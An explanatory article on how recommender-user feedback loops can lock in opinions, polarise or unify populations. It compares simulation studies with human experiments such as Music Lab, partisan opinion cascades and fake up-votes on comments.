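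If the recommender explores only at the first step, each user keeps getting the same randomly drawn item forever. The user's long-run opinion is then:

η × prejudice + (1 − η) × first item, where η = α / (α + γ)

Across the population, opinions settle into a blend of the original distribution of prejudices and the distribution of available items.

In the main example, prejudices and items both follow a bell curve centred on zero with the same standard deviation. The table gives the outcome for different values of η, the weight on the prejudice. The unit is the original standard deviation, and the typical movement is the root-mean-square change. The last column is a further calculation from the same assumptions.

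| Weight on prejudice (η) | Spread of final opinions | Typical movement per person | Share who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.13 | 42% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 50% |

As η approaches 0, every user adopts the opinion of the first item they receive. Half of them change sides, but the final distribution is identical to the original because the items had the same distribution as the prejudices. The rows for η = 0.8 and η = 0.2 may be more troubling for anyone who relies on polls, because both populations end up with exactly the same spread even though people in the second have moved four times as far.

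The recommender in this example does not learn from clicks, because it repeats its first choice whatever reward it gets. To test whether the pattern holds when the recommender learns, Lanzetti and colleagues simulated recommenders that explored at intervals of 1 to 21 steps. When prejudice had little weight, settings that shifted individuals more tended to shift the population's distribution less. This pattern faded as prejudice gained weight. They scaled each measure by its own largest value, so the comparison shows which settings produced larger shifts, but not that the population's distribution stayed still.

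The movements also cancel out only if the available items roughly match the opinions people already hold. In another of their simulations, 5,000 users started with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 2, but the items were centred on zero. Most users moved down, and so did the whole distribution. An ordinary poll would detect this shift.

Their results also show that one-sided articles need not divide the public. In one simulation, the items clustered around −1 and +1, users had no lasting prejudice, and the recommender drew a new item every third step. Opinions still ended up in roughly a bell curve, because most users kept receiving items from both clusters. According to the no-exploration formula, the same users and articles would have produced two camps if each user had kept getting their first item.

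### What opinion polls can miss

The same cancellation can happen in the news app. Suppose half the residents start at +0.30 and half at −0.30, and one in five on each side gets stuck in a feed that opposes their prejudice. A poll that records only whether people are for or against the charge will show a 50–50 split before and after, although a fifth of the city has changed sides. Asking how strongly people feel would reveal more, because most residents have moved to +0.60 or −0.60.

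If the city holds a referendum, opinion swaps that cancel out do not affect the result, but they still matter to anyone asking whether the app has manipulated its users.

Pollsters usually question a new sample of people each time. Hillygus and Snell (2015) explain in *Longitudinal Surveys* that this can detect shifts in society as a whole but not changes within individuals. Polls during American election campaigns typically find about 5% of voters undecided at any time, but surveys that return to the same people show that these are not always the same 5%. *Longitudinal Surveys* by Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), an entry in a methods encyclopedia, calls this the difference between net change and gross change. Gross change counts everybody who changed, including people whose changes cancel out.

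Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, can therefore detect changes that ordinary polls miss. They can also suggest changes that did not happen, because someone may answer an ambiguous question differently the second time without having changed their mind. Hillygus and Snell cite a 1975 reanalysis of early American election panels, which attributed much of the apparent instability in voters' preferences to unreliable questions. If researchers ask the same question at least three times, they can estimate this error and correct for it.

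Even an accurate panel would show only that people's opinions had changed. To tell whether the recommender had changed them, researchers would also need comparable residents with a coin-flip feed.

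## Do other models and simulations agree?

Other researchers have kept the feedback loop between a recommender and its users but changed the content, the users or the links between them. Most of their models also amplify small differences, but the outcomes vary. Some simulated populations split into camps, some converge on one opinion, and some barely change their opinions. Most of this variation comes from a few assumptions, including one that cannot be tested in a model with only two positions.

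### Adding moderate content

The news app has no balanced articles. Ella Davidson and Mengbin Ye tested the effect of such content in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, which simulates 500 users of a video app similar to TikTok. They varied the number of evenly spaced positions the videos could take. Users can like a video, dislike it or do neither. The recommender scores each position by the user's past likes and watch time and by the position's popularity among all users, then uses a softmax rule to choose what to show.

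Davidson and Ye simulated each setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time. They started with either a neutral population, whose opinions cluster around zero, or a polarised one with two peaks. When the only videos were at −1 and +1, both populations became much more extreme and more divided, and users liked more than 90% of what they saw. With three to nine video positions, opinions moved closer together. With eleven or more, opinions changed little, because most users could get videos close to their existing opinions.

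One neutral video makes so much difference because users in this model like videos close to their own opinion, and a mild supporter is closer to neutrality than to total support. A resident at 0.30 likes a neutral video 99.9% of the time, a video at +1 about 49% of the time, and a video at −1 less than 1% of the time. An endless run of neutral videos would bring this resident down to about 0.05, while an endless run of +1 videos would take them to 0.93.

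### Do people click on their own side or on what is close to them?

The two-position model's click formula is 1/2 + 1/2 × opinion × position. For articles at −1 and +1, this always gives the same answer as a different formula:

probability of a click = 1 − 1/2 × distance between opinion and position

Readers click on articles that take their side under the first formula, and on articles close to their own opinion under the second. The difference appears only when the app also has a neutral article, at 0. Every reader has a 50% chance of clicking on it under the first formula, while a reader at 0.30 has an 85% chance under the second.

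The table adds a neutral article for the reader in the running example (prejudice 0.30, α = γ = 0.15). The leading article gets 95% of showings and the other two share the rest. An article can keep its lead only if it has the highest click rate at the opinion it produces.

| Leading article | Long-run opinion | If clicks follow the side taken | If clicks follow closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (+1) | +0.61 | Lasts: 81%, against 50% for neutral | Lasts: 81%, against 69% for neutral |
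| Neutral (0) | +0.15 | Fails: 50%, against 58% for +1 | Lasts: 93%, against 58% for +1 |
| Against (−1) | −0.31 | Lasts: 66%, against 50% for neutral | Fails: 66%, against 84% for neutral |

If users click according to which side an article takes, adding a neutral article makes no difference, and the feed can still lock in to either extreme. But if they click more on articles closer to their own opinion, the hostile feed can no longer last, and early luck only affects whether they end up firmly or mildly supportive. The company would also prefer the neutral feed, which gets clicks on about 90% of showings, compared with 79% for the friendly one.

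Whether moderate articles help therefore depends on how real readers choose, which no simulation can determine. Davidson and Ye combine both ideas in their model, where users like videos that are close to their opinion but watch more of a video when it takes their side strongly. As a result, users always watch half of a neutral video, however well it suits them, which the researchers list as a limitation.

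### Adding popularity

The same simulations also varied how much weight the recommender gave to a video's popularity among all users. With eleven positions available, polarisation rose when popularity counted for less than half of the score and fell when it counted for more. Above half, one video usually went viral and drew most users towards it.

The viral video was nearly always neutral or close to it, because both starting populations are centred on zero and users like videos close to their own opinions. In one run, the viral video was at 0.1, and opinions gathered between 0.1 and 0.2. An audience that leaned one way would probably gather somewhere else. Except when there are just two positions, the model allows only one viral video at a time, so it leaves out the case where each camp has its own hit.

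A short memory has the opposite effect here from the one in the news app, where old clicks preserve an early lead. If the recommender measures popularity only by the likes in the previous step, those likes create an early lead, and the recommender locks on to whichever video did best at the start. With a longer memory, videos go viral only if the recommender gives popularity more weight.

Davidson and Ye also conclude that neutral populations are more susceptible to polarisation than already polarised ones. With 21 positions and a recommender that strongly exploited what it had learned, the average squared opinion rose by about 69% in the neutral population and fell in the polarised one. But the neutral population started at 0.14 and the polarised one at 0.27, so even after rising to 0.24, the neutral population was less extreme than the polarised one had been at the start. The neutral population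 moved further partly because its opinions were less extreme to begin with, which left more room for them to shift outwards.

### Learning from similar users

Many real recommenders use collaborative filtering, which suggests to each user what similar users have chosen. Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023) studied a simple version in *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*. Users in their model start with no history or preferences and click on whatever the recommender picks. Its choices depend on a popularity bias, which favours items with more past clicks, and a similarity bias, which gives more weight to users with similar histories.

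The popularity bias is an exponent, and its critical value is 1. Suppose a user has made 60% of their clicks on one item and 40% on another, and the recommender uses only this user's clicks. With a bias of 0.5, the next click goes to the leading item with probability 0.55, so the lead tends to shrink. With a bias of 2, the probability is 0.69, so the lead grows until the user sees nothing else. With a bias of exactly 1, the probability is 0.60, and the process is the same as Pólya's urn.

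The similarity bias determines whether everybody ends up with the same item. Two users who have settled on different items still have a tiny overlap in their histories, say a similarity of 0.01. A bias of 0.5 turns this into a weight of 0.1, which is enough for the larger group to draw in the smaller one. A bias of 2 turns it into 0.0001, and the groups stop influencing each other. The critical value is again 1, which gives three possible outcomes:

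| Popularity bias | Similarity bias | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Any | Disorder: users click on everything equally |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | Consensus: everyone settles on the same item |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | Polarisation: groups settle on different items |

Users can still reach consensus when both biases are above 1, but only by chance. With two users, two items and very strong biases, the first clicks decide the outcome, and the users agree half the time. For N users and M items, the probability of agreement is M^(1−N). With ten users and five items, that is about one in two million.

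This population split comes entirely from chance, as in the two-position model with separate counts. However, Bellina and colleagues do not place the items on a scale, so their users cannot become more extreme. Ordinary collaborative filtering sets both exponents to 1, which puts it on the boundary, where users develop favourites but keep clicking on other things.

### One learner for everybody

Some systems learn from all their users and give them all the same answer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* represents a language model as an adviser to a group of people who are all estimating the same quantity. At each step, everyone makes their own noisy observation. The adviser combines the users' beliefs and broadcasts the result, which users treat as independent evidence. They therefore count their own opinions twice, and the adviser then learns from the inflated beliefs.

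What matters is the strength of the loop:

loop strength = number of users × adviser's trust in each user × each user's trust in the adviser

Each round trip multiplies the group's confidence by the loop strength. If this is below 1, the echo dies away and the group reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the earliest observations dominate permanently. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the loop strength above 1. In simulations, beliefs converged on the truth at a loop strength of 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a false value at 1.1.

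"False" here includes very small errors. Under the model's equations, the final belief would typically miss the truth by about 2% of the error in a single observation, given 100 users, a loop strength of 1.1 and equal trust in both directions. The early observations are independent, so most of their errors cancel out. Shared errors, such as a common prejudice, would not cancel, and the loop would make the group just as confident in them.

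A second simulation replaced the equations with 100 agents run by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Another copy of the model read all their opinions and sent back a summary, presented as an expert's. On one topic, whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, opinions started in two groups. After 200 rounds, almost all of them had merged into one. A pooled recommender has a similar effect in the two-position model.

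### Creators who follow their audience

The articles in the news app never change, but writers and video makers often adapt to the people who like their work. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let both users and creators change. They represent each user and each creator by an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions. A user and a creator match well if their arrows point the same way and badly if they point in opposite ways. Users turn towards creators they like and away from creators they dislike. Among the users who see their work, creators turn towards those who like it and away from those who dislike it.

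A recommender might try to keep such a system diverse by guaranteeing every creator some exposure to every user. Lin and colleagues proved that this does not prevent polarisation, under four conditions:

- At every step, the recommender shows each creator to each user with at least some fixed probability above zero.
- Whenever a user likes or dislikes what they see, their preferences move by at least a minimum amount, L.
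- The users' rate of change is below 1/2, and the creators' rate is at most L/2 times the users' rate.
- Creators react to whether a user likes them, but not to how much.

From almost any starting point, all the arrows then end up arbitrarily close to a single direction or to two opposite directions. The theorem's definition of polarisation includes both outcomes, complete agreement as well as a split.

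The proof shows that some finite sequence of recommendations always leads to such a state. Guaranteed exposure gives every sequence a positive probability, so the system eventually reaches the state and then never leaves it. The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of how long this takes. For 100 users, 50 creators and a fairly even softmax, its lower bound on the probability of a single required step is about 10^−257. Simulations of that size provide stronger evidence. They nearly always moved towards polarisation within 1,000 steps, even though they broke some of the theorem's conditions.

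Guaranteed exposure fails here because people move away from what they dislike. In the two-position model, readers move towards the view in a hostile headline, so seeing both sides moderates their opinions. The experiment on climate sceptics supports the two-position model on this point, but it covered only one topic, and people may react differently to a hostile post from a stranger.

Lin and colleagues also found that more selective recommendations reduced polarisation, which seems to contradict the models with fixed content. They measured how closely creators' arrows lined up, where 1 means they all point in the same or opposite directions. The score was 1.00 when users could see any of the 50 creators, 0.50 when each user saw only their ten best matches, and 0.27 when they saw only the single best one. Random arrows in ten dimensions would also score about 0.27, so creators stayed roughly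 as varied as they began when users saw only their best match.

This happens because broad recommendations give every creator the same audience, so they all adapt in the same direction, while narrow recommendations give each creator a separate audience to follow. But a user who sees only their best match gets no variety. The society splits into many small niches instead of two camps, which a critic of filter bubbles probably wouldn't consider an improvement.

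### Users who resist

The reader in the news app never notices that their opinion is changing. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh consider users who notice and click less. In their main example, the user starts at −1 and the platform keeps recommending an item at +1. A user who always clicks ends up at about +0.38. A user who halves their clicking with each block of eight steps soon stops clicking and returns to −1. A third user cuts back only when their opinion has drifted by more than 0.1. This user ends each block close to −1 but still reads some of what the platform recommends.

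The third strategy can be best for a user who values both the content and their original opinion. If the two matter equally and each click is worth one point, always clicking gives a long-run score of −0.19 and quitting gives zero. Cutting back just enough can give a positive score.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, by the same researchers, makes clicking random and adds friends who influence each other. Each time a user's opinion is too far from where it started, their probability of clicking falls by a fixed factor. The researchers proved that this probability eventually falls to zero if constant clicking would push the user past their tolerance, everybody else always clicks, and the user does not influence anyone else. The result depends partly on the rule that the probability never rises again, even after the opinion has recovered.

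Quitting does not fully protect a user either, because their friends are still clicking. With the weights from the first paper, a neutral resident who stopped clicking would still end up at +0.27 if their friends had settled at +0.60.

The platform in these proofs always recommends the same item, so they cover persuasion but not learning. Users' clicks also depend on how far their opinions have drifted, not on whether they agree with the item. The results show that people could limit the recommender's influence by monitoring their own opinions, but not how many people do so.

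Belkin and Madsen (2025), in *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, tested whether better reasoning would reduce polarisation by simulating Bayesian users, who revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability. Personalised recommendations still increased polarisation, by a small but statistically significant amount. People who reason well can still disagree if they see different evidence, so the effect doesn't require faulty reasoning. Giving users a preference for novelty made no significant difference. Statistical significance means less in a simulation than in an experiment on people, because researchers can make even a tiny effect significant by running the program more times, so the small size of the effect is more informative.

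### Users who choose whom to follow

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates a social network of 500 users who each follow about 15 others and also see ten recommended posts at each step. Users ignore posts that are more than 0.45 from their own opinion and move towards the rest. They can also stop following somebody they disagree with and follow the writer of a recommended post instead.

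The researchers compared a recommender that selects posts with similar opinions to one that selects accounts with shared connections. They simulated each of 1,024 combinations of settings 36 times. When users changed their opinions and connections at similar rates, the opinion-matching recommender led people to follow mostly others who agreed with them before opinions in the whole population had moved apart. An opinion poll at that stage would not reveal the division in the network.

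Segregation did not always lead to a split. If nobody reposted anything, populations on this path nearly always reached consensus. With reposting, a substantial share of them split into separate camps. Among the populations that reached consensus, those with the opinion-matching recommender were also less likely to go through a period of high polarisation first. The recommender therefore had a more consistent effect on how opinions developed than on the final outcome. It was also given everyone's opinions instead of learning them from clicks, so these simulations leave out the early errors that cause lock-in in the news app.

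In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Nasim Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) replaced the opinion formula with language models. Each of 100 agents had an opinion on remote work and a level of stubbornness, wrote posts in ordinary language, and updated its opinion after reading other agents' posts. Without recommendations, an agent's posts reached only its connections. The researchers then either added 200 recommended connections at the start or showed each post to four extra agents. In both cases, they chose whom to recommend by shared connections alone or by a mix of network closeness and similar opinions.

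After 200 steps, the variance of opinions was 0.64 without recommendations and between 0.05 and 0.12 higher with them. But the recommendations also meant that agents read more posts. When the researchers stopped each run at the same total number of readings, the differences shrank:

| Measure | No recommendations | With recommendations, 200 steps | With recommendations, equal readings |
|---|---|---|---|
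| Variance of opinions | 0.64 | 0.69 to 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| Average distance from zero | 0.80 | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.87 |

About half of the increase in extremity disappeared, so a good part of the effect came from how much the agents read rather than what the recommender chose. The remaining differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and each condition had only ten runs.

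The agents' own tendencies probably contributed too. After reading a more moderate post from their own side, they became more extreme in about a fifth of cases. After a post from the other side, they moved further away from it in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. Even without recommendations, opinions were far from neutral. But these agents can respond to details that a formula leaves out. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues added a dismissive sentence to a post, its average effect on readers who disagreed fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

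### Which assumptions decide the outcome?

The models differ most in how people react to what they see and in what there is to see.

| Model | How opinions or choices change | Available content | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-position model | Towards every headline | Two extremes | One-sided feeds and more extreme readers |
| Davidson and Ye | Towards videos, in proportion to watch time | Two extremes | Extreme camps |
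| Davidson and Ye | The same | Three to nine positions | Opinions gather around a popular video |
| Bellina and colleagues | Users click on what the recommender picks | Items with no scale | Disorder, consensus or separate groups |
| *The Lock-in Hypothesis* | Towards a shared summary | One answer for everybody | Confident agreement |
| Lin and colleagues | Towards what users like, away from what they dislike | Creators who adapt | One cluster or two opposite ones |
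| Zhao and colleagues | Towards posts within 0.45 | Other users' posts | Consensus or camps |

The two-position model's strongest result needs four conditions to hold together. The first is that people move towards what they see. If they don't (γ is zero), the limits on prejudice shrink to zero and any reader with a leaning eventually gets a feed that matches that leaning. The same applies to users who protect their opinions, and Lin and colleagues likewise found less polarisation when they fixed some of the users' characteristics.

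Clicks must also rise with agreement, since otherwise a one-sided feed would not get the extra clicks that sustain it. The recommender must then respond sharply to small differences. Bellina and colleagues found a threshold of sharpness below which nothing locks in, and the earlier model with a softmax recommender has one too. The model with adaptable creators is an exception, because sharp selection there keeps the creators apart.

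The fourth condition, that moderate content is missing or unpopular, matters most for whether people become extreme. Lock-in can happen with any kind of content, but a feed cannot move readers to the extremes if its most successful articles are moderate. A news app that covers the congestion charge would probably have plenty of balanced articles, so the two-position model is more relevant to topics where nearly everything published takes a side.

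Whether the population splits depends on a separate choice about how much users share. Models where everybody gets the same recommendations tend to produce agreement, though it may be on something extreme or false. Models where users have separate histories or audiences tend to produce groups.

### How well do the models match real data?

A simulation can prove that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an outcome. It can also refute a general claim, as Lin and colleagues did with the claim that guaranteed exposure always preserves diversity. But predicting how often an outcome occurs on a real platform requires realistic parameter values, and researchers chose the values in most of these models by hand.

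The results can depend heavily on how easily users are influenced. In the main simulations by Davidson and Ye, one hostile video moves a resident from 0.30 to 0.09, which is 0.56 standard deviations of opinion in the neutral population. The climate sceptics moved about an eighth as far after reading a whole article. When Davidson and Ye repeated their simulations with less easily influenced users, they saw similar patterns but much smaller effects. For these users, the hostile video moves the resident by about 0.13 standard deviations, and an endless run of +1 videos takes them to 0.43 instead of 0.93.

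Some of the researchers used real data, but only for part of the loop. Lin and colleagues took their users' starting preferences from MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings, and simulated the rest. Bellina and colleagues compared their model with listening histories from the music site last.fm. They set the popularity bias to 1 because the data looked like the boundary case, and found that a similarity bias of just under 2 fitted best. Even then, the model could not fully reproduce how unequal the artists' popularity was. Real listeners also have different tastes from the start, which could produce much the same pattern without any feedback. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* reports sudden and lasting falls in the diversity of what people wrote to chatbots after new GPT versions came out, but also some increases over time.

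None of these datasets records opinions. Zhao and colleagues leave fitting their model to real events for future work, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues say it is still unclear how well language-model agents reflect human behaviour. To calibrate the whole loop, researchers would need to combine a panel survey with a record of every item the platform showed each person and whether they clicked on it. They would also need to give some of those people feeds chosen by coin flip, for comparison.

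## Do early random outcomes entrench majorities among real people?

If most headlines in a real news app end up supporting the congestion charge, that result alone doesn't show whether readers preferred that side all along or whether it gained an early lead by chance. With a simulation, researchers can find out by running it again from the start. With people, the closest they can come is to divide participants at random into separate groups, or "worlds", that start out identical and cannot see each other. If an option wins in one world and loses in another, chance must have played a part.

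Small groups would differ somewhat even if everyone chose alone, so these experiments also include people who cannot see others' choices. In most of the experiments, people influence each other through visible choices, and no program learns what to show them.

### Eight copies of a music market

The best-known of these experiments is Music Lab, an online music market that Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight worlds, where they also saw how many times earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.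 Every count started at zero.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so popular songs had no better position than others. The second time, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

In both versions, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people choosing alone. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose alone. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. Songs that did best among people choosing alone rarely did badly in any world, and those that did worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

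Chance clearly affected how successful a song became. The variation in shares is weaker evidence that chance determined which song came first, because a song with 10% of downloads in one world and 5% in another counts as unpredictable even if it came first in both.

### Which party takes which side

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether the two main US parties could swap sides on an issue. They asked 2,271 Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. They divided participants into ten separate groups, or "worlds". In eight worlds, participants saw which party had been more likely to agree so far, with the statement in blue if Democrats led and in red if Republicans did. In the other two, participants answered without this information.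 Showing the information allowed an opinion cascade to form, in which each person follows those before them.

Among people who identified strongly with their party, the average gap between the parties' rates of agreement was 10 percentage points without the information and 29 points with it. The party more likely to agree differed between worlds on 13 of the 20 issues. For example, in one world most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the parties' positions were reversed.

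The first ten people to answer strongly influenced those who came later. The gap between the parties among those ten predicted the later gap, with a correlation of 0.67. The answers of people who had no information about others predicted it less well, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

A second experiment, with 2,310 people, turned the survey into a game. Before giving their own opinion, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would be more likely to agree, with a $100 prize for accuracy. The game weakened social influence, which Macy and colleagues had expected it to strengthen. In the worlds with party information, 38% of predictions went against what earlier participants had done, probably because the tasks drew attention to the issue itself. Early luck also mattered less, since the correlation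 with the first ten answers fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the uninfluenced answers was 0.69.

In this experiment the camps already existed and chance helped to decide which positions they took, whereas in the two-position model with separate feeds the camps have yet to form and chance can decide who joins which. The design also made influence unusually strong, because the researchers chose issues on which few people had firm views, coloured the answer buttons and began each question with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican".

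### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomised experiment on a working website. They did not name the site, but it resembled Reddit, according to MIT News. Over five months, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, starting some with a fake up-vote and others with a fake down-vote.

The false up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. The false down-vote had no lasting effect overall. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary of the work, that some users corrected the down-vote and others added their own, and the two reactions cancelled out.

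A false vote might change a comment's score by changing voters' judgement of it or by attracting different voters. The researchers observed the same users repeatedly, so they could look for both. They found little sign that false votes attracted different kinds of voters, but the share of up-votes rose within some groups of users. Taylor concludes that changed opinions explain at least a significant part of the effect on scores. These are opinions of the comment, not of the issue it discusses.

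The experiment ran each comment's history only once, but random assignment across so many comments gives a reliable average effect. The experiment doesn't show that the effect would have survived heavy voting. The comments received 308,515 ratings from other users, according to UPI (2013), or about three each, and one false vote is a large part of such a short history.

### Early leads that faded

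A lead can influence people and still shrink. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which participants guessed which of two urns a coloured ball had come from after seeing earlier guesses. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants followed them. That is strong influence, but because 77% is below 90%, the wrong answer's share falls and the next person sees a smaller majority. When around 64% of earlier guesses were wrong, only 57% of participants followed them. A lead lasts only if people choose the leading option at least as often as their predecessors did.

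Music Lab showed signs of the same correction. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with their ranking among people who chose alone. The table shows the correlations averaged over the eight worlds, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The last column gives the correlation for a sample of people choosing alone, which is below 1 because samples vary.

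| Display | First half | Second half | People choosing alone, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| List ranked by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With the grid, later downloads followed people's own tastes about as closely as if nobody could see the counts. With the ranked list, the correction was still incomplete when the experiment ended, and in one of the eight worlds the correlation between downloads and tastes fell.

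*Leading the Herd astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a harder test, which gave bad songs a false lead. Partway through a version of the market with 12,207 participants, the researchers swapped the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and second-last, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt looked at the 20 pairs in which the swap had put the less appealing song ahead, and found that its lead shrank in every one. In the second half of the remaining run, even the original number one got more downloads than the song that had replaced it, narrowly in one world (75 to 74) and clearly in the other (99 to 58).

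None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the correction would end. Van de Rijt therefore recruited 5,068 people for a new one with seven choices between two options, such as pieces of modern art, green ideas and film stars standing for president. When people chose alone, between 31% and 41% picked the less popular option in each pair. The experiment then displayed counts and bars that gave this option a false lead of about 93% to 7%. The first hundred participants chose it about half the time, and later ones chose it less often. In all seven cases, the option people preferred on their own ended up with the majority.

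The effect of early luck also faded on a crowdfunding site. In an earlier study, van de Rijt and colleagues gave new projects zero, one or four donations at random. Projects given four donations later attracted about eight times as many as those given none, but about the same number in each group reached their funding goal.

### Why some leads last

Macy and colleagues knew of van de Rijt's reanalysis and looked for self-correction in their own worlds by comparing the first, middle and last thirds of participants. They found no sign that the worlds were becoming more alike. They attribute the difference from Music Lab to what people could see. In Music Lab, every download of an unpopular song raised its count and slightly weakened the leader's appeal to the next person. Their own participants saw only which party was ahead, so a lead of one percentage point looked the same as a lead of 40.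 Dissenters had no effect on later participants until there were enough of them to change the leader.

Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, turned this into a general condition. They use two quantities:

- d, the difference in appeal, is how much more often people choose the better-liked option when the two are equally popular.
- M, the marginal majority effect, is the jump in the less-liked option's chance of being chosen as it moves from just behind to just ahead.

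When the less-liked option has just taken the lead, people choose it with probability 1/2 + (M − d)/2. If M is larger than d, this is more than half, so its narrow majority grows. Suppose that when neither option is ahead, people choose the less-liked one 45% of the time and the other 55%, so d is 0.10. With M = 0.20, they choose the less-liked option 55% of the time once it is just ahead, and it can keep its lead. With M = 0.06, they choose it only 48% of the time, and it loses the lead again.

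The condition makes lock-in possible but not certain, because the less-liked option first has to get ahead by luck. The researchers derived a minimum probability for this, which is 13% when M is 0.20 and d is 0.10. They use "lock-in" more narrowly than in the two-position model, to mean only a lasting majority for the less-liked option.

They tested the condition on data from van de Rijt's experiment, the political survey and a set of 30 quiz questions, each put to at least ten worlds of 100 people. M was larger than d for 29 questions, and the less-liked option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of them. It did so for only 5 of the 26 questions where M was no larger than d. The less-liked option finished ahead in 103 of the 280 individual runs where M was larger than d, and in 8 of the 249 where it was not.

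These figures fit well, but the main analysis used the same answers to estimate M and to determine the winner. A test on separate data gave more moderate support. Some of the quiz majorities might also have reversed if more than 100 people had answered.

The condition explains why two careful experiments seemed to contradict each other. In Van de Rijt's experiment, the options differed in appeal by 0.19 to 0.38, while the clearest jumps at the halfway point were 0.17 or less. In the other experiment, the political statements were close to neutral, and every lead was displayed the same way. Gelastopoulos and colleagues also found that people followed a bare majority most on geometry questions, which require expertise, and less on visual puzzles and matters of taste.

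#### When popular options are easier to find

People in these experiments could usually choose the unpopular option, but in a less publicised part of van de Rijt's experiment they often couldn't. The program linked each new participant to two earlier ones at random and offered only what those two had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, it recorded that choice automatically. Popular options were therefore more likely to be offered, as well as having higher counts.

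A short calculation shows how much this helps a leader. If a share x of earlier choices went to the leader, and people who see both options choose it with probability p, its share among new choices is x² + 2x(1 − x)p. The change from x is:

x(1 − x)(2p − 1)

The lead grows whenever p is above one half. If the leader has a 93% share and both options are always visible, at least 93% of people must choose it to keep its share from falling. With limited exposure, just over 50% of those with a real choice is enough, because only 13% of new entries involve one.

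In two of the seven cases, the less-liked option got more than half of the real choices (53.6% for the presidential candidates and 55.1% for the green ideas), and van de Rijt reports that both locked in. With about 550 people answering each question, 53.6% isn't clearly above half. The result still supports his wider conclusion that inferior options stay ahead mainly when something keeps people from trying the alternatives.

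#### When people differ

A population's average opinion can hide how divided it is. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, studied this with a model in which people see an item's average rating before they give their own. Each new rating is:

λ × average shown + (1 − λ) × own opinion

where λ measures how easily the person is influenced. If λ is unrelated to people's opinions, the average rating ends up at the true average opinion, whatever the first few people say. If it is related, the result can be badly wrong without any luck. Suppose half the people would give a rating of 1 and have λ = 0.8, while the other half would give 0 and have λ = 0.2. The average settles at 0.2 instead of 0.5 every time. A lasting distortion is therefore not in itself a sign that early ratings decided the outcome.

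Early ratings can decide the outcome when λ depends on how far the average is from a person's own opinion. In an example from Kontalexi and colleagues, a strongly divided population has two stable averages, while a less divided one has one. They describe the people in this example as less influenced by distant averages, which conflicts with their own theorem that such people always produce a single outcome. The theorem is correct, and two outcomes require people to be more influenced by averages far from their own opinion.

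For example, suppose opinions are evenly split between 0 and 1, and the early ratings average 0.7. If the camp at 0 has λ = 0.9 and the camp at 1 has λ = 0.5, the next ratings average 0.74 and the early lead grows. With the two λ values swapped, the next ratings average 0.54 and the lead shrinks. So division makes a population vulnerable to early luck only if the losing side defers to the majority.

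### How close is this to a learning recommender?

The news app's rule builds in a very large marginal majority effect, because even the smallest lead in click rate raises a position's share of showings from 5% to 95%. This happens even if readers don't know or care what is popular. In that respect the app resembles the political survey, where the display did not depend on the size of the lead, and the limited-exposure experiment, where people often could not see the alternative.

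Music Lab and van de Rijt's experiment counted choices, while the app divides clicks by showings. Suppose readers' opinions stay fixed at 0.30 in favour of the charge, and 95% of the headlines in their feed oppose it. Out of a thousand headlines, the opposing ones would get about 332 clicks and the supporting ones about 33. A chart based on total clicks would keep the opposing position on top indefinitely, but the app would compare click rates of 35% and 65% and switch to the supporting position. A popularity chart can therefore lock in a position that readers dislike without changing their opinions, whereas the app can do so only if the feed changes them.

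The experiments provide the least evidence about that change. Most participants made each choice once and then left, and the next person arrived with opinions that earlier choices in that world had not affected. These fresh opinions corrected the false leads. A personalised feed has only one reader, so no newcomers arrive to correct it. Van de Rijt's results are therefore more relevant to a large pooled audience, where early luck usually fades in the model too.

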